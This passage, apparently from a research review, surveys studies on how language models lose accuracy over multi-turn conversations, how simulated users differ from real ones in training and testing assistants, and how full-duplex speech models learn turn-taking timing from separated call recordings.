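Newer models still lose accuracy, but less than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test, the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These points are not directly comparable with Laban's percentages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of loss whether or not a model could look up documents.

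Tests with other designs have had mixed results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, though this may be because follow-up questions are harder. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models keep using the right evidence from a user's history as a conversation develops, GPT-5's performance was nearly stable. Scale AI found that models find it particularly hard to revise their own earlier answers, which fits Laban's explanation.

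### Simulated users

Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user eventually supplies every fact and never changes its mind. Developers use similar simulated users to train and test assistants, much as the Overcooked researchers used players cloned from human games.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups played airline or online shop customers dealing with the same automated agent. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared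 with each other. The people were acting out assigned roles, so real customers might differ even more from the simulators.

Other studies find similar differences. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users in coding and writing. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Yet when the same simulator judged search results, it ranked search systems much as human assessors did.

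Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) asked whether a more realistic simulated user produces a better assistant in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small model by reinforcement learning, with other models scoring whole conversations. One copy practised with a language model told to act like a user, and another with a model trained on what real users had written to chatbots. 283 people then compared the assistants.

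People preferred the first copy to the original model 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement, and preferred the second to the original 58% of the time. In automated tests, the second copy's advantage over the first was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and programming, where success depends less on adapting to the user. A larger model acting as a user did not produce a better assistant, but a larger model trained on the chat logs did.

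Simulators trained on chat logs look weaker on Zhou's index. One scored only 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models. But Zhou and colleagues measured how closely it resembled customers in an assigned role, a setting far from the open-ended chats it had learned from. Suh and colleagues measured its usefulness for training an assistant to take part in such chats.

Suh and colleagues' logs also have an advantage over Liu's because they record people reacting to a machine, so they contain some reactions that a log of two people would lack. But the chats date from 2023 and 2024, and people may respond differently to newer assistants.

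### Timing and overlap

People who are speaking have to judge when the other person is about to finish, but people typing in a chat don't. A log of speech therefore has to preserve timing and overlap if a learner is to copy the speakers. Liu's robot avoided much of this problem because customers touched a phone to mark the start and end of what they said. For a later dataset from the same kind of shop, Kyoto University warns that the logged times show when people switched the recording on and off, which may not be exactly when they spoke.

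*The Timing Bottleneck* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) tested five commercial speech recognisers on natural conversation in six languages. Overlapping talk was a major source of errors, and the software was especially poor at recognising small conversational words such as "huh?" and the "mm-hm" that tells a speaker to go on. A model trained on such transcripts would miss some of the words people use to coordinate a conversation.

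*Full-duplex* speech models listen and speak at the same time, which lets them avoid transcription. Moshi, an early example that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses one stream of sound for the user and another for itself. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in a little more of the user's sound and produces a little of its own, which may be silence. It can therefore learn when to start, stop or murmur agreement without separate rules for taking turns.

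To learn conversation from recorded talk, a model needs recordings that keep the two speakers separate. Most recorded speech mixes them, so Kyutai first trained its model on a very large amount of ordinary audio. It then used about 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each caller recorded separately, followed by artificial conversations between a user and an assistant. The telephone calls preserve overlaps and pauses that a transcript would lose. But they show only how people time their speech with each other, and a caller may wait longer or interrupt sooner when talking to a machine.

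### Have language models refuted the EMCA argument?

Typed chat is the most favourable case for learning from logs. The two sides cannot see or hear each other, so the text contains nearly everything that passes between them. The claim that a log preserves people's movements but not how they agree on what those movements mean is therefore weakest here. Language models answer questions, apologise and revise their replies when a user corrects them, which shows that records can teach such skills. Liu's robot, which had no practice in the shop, supports the same conclusion on a small scale.

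The evidence still supports the narrower claim that a good fit to a log does not guarantee competence. The customers in Liu's study and the chatbot users in Shaikh and colleagues' logs did much of the conversational repair. Both kinds of machine could often respond when someone else pointed out a problem, but were much worse at detecting one first. The logs may not be the cause, since human conversations contain many clarifying questions and preference training seems to have made some models less likely to ask them.

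We also cannot attribute the conversational ability of today's assistants to logs alone, because developers combine text, example conversations and training on the model's own replies. The controlled experiments suggest that the last of these helps or hurts depending on what it rewards and who the partner is. Preference training on single replies reduced grounding, and practice with a model acting as a user brought no detectable gain with real people. Practice did help when the simulated user had been trained on logs of real chats.
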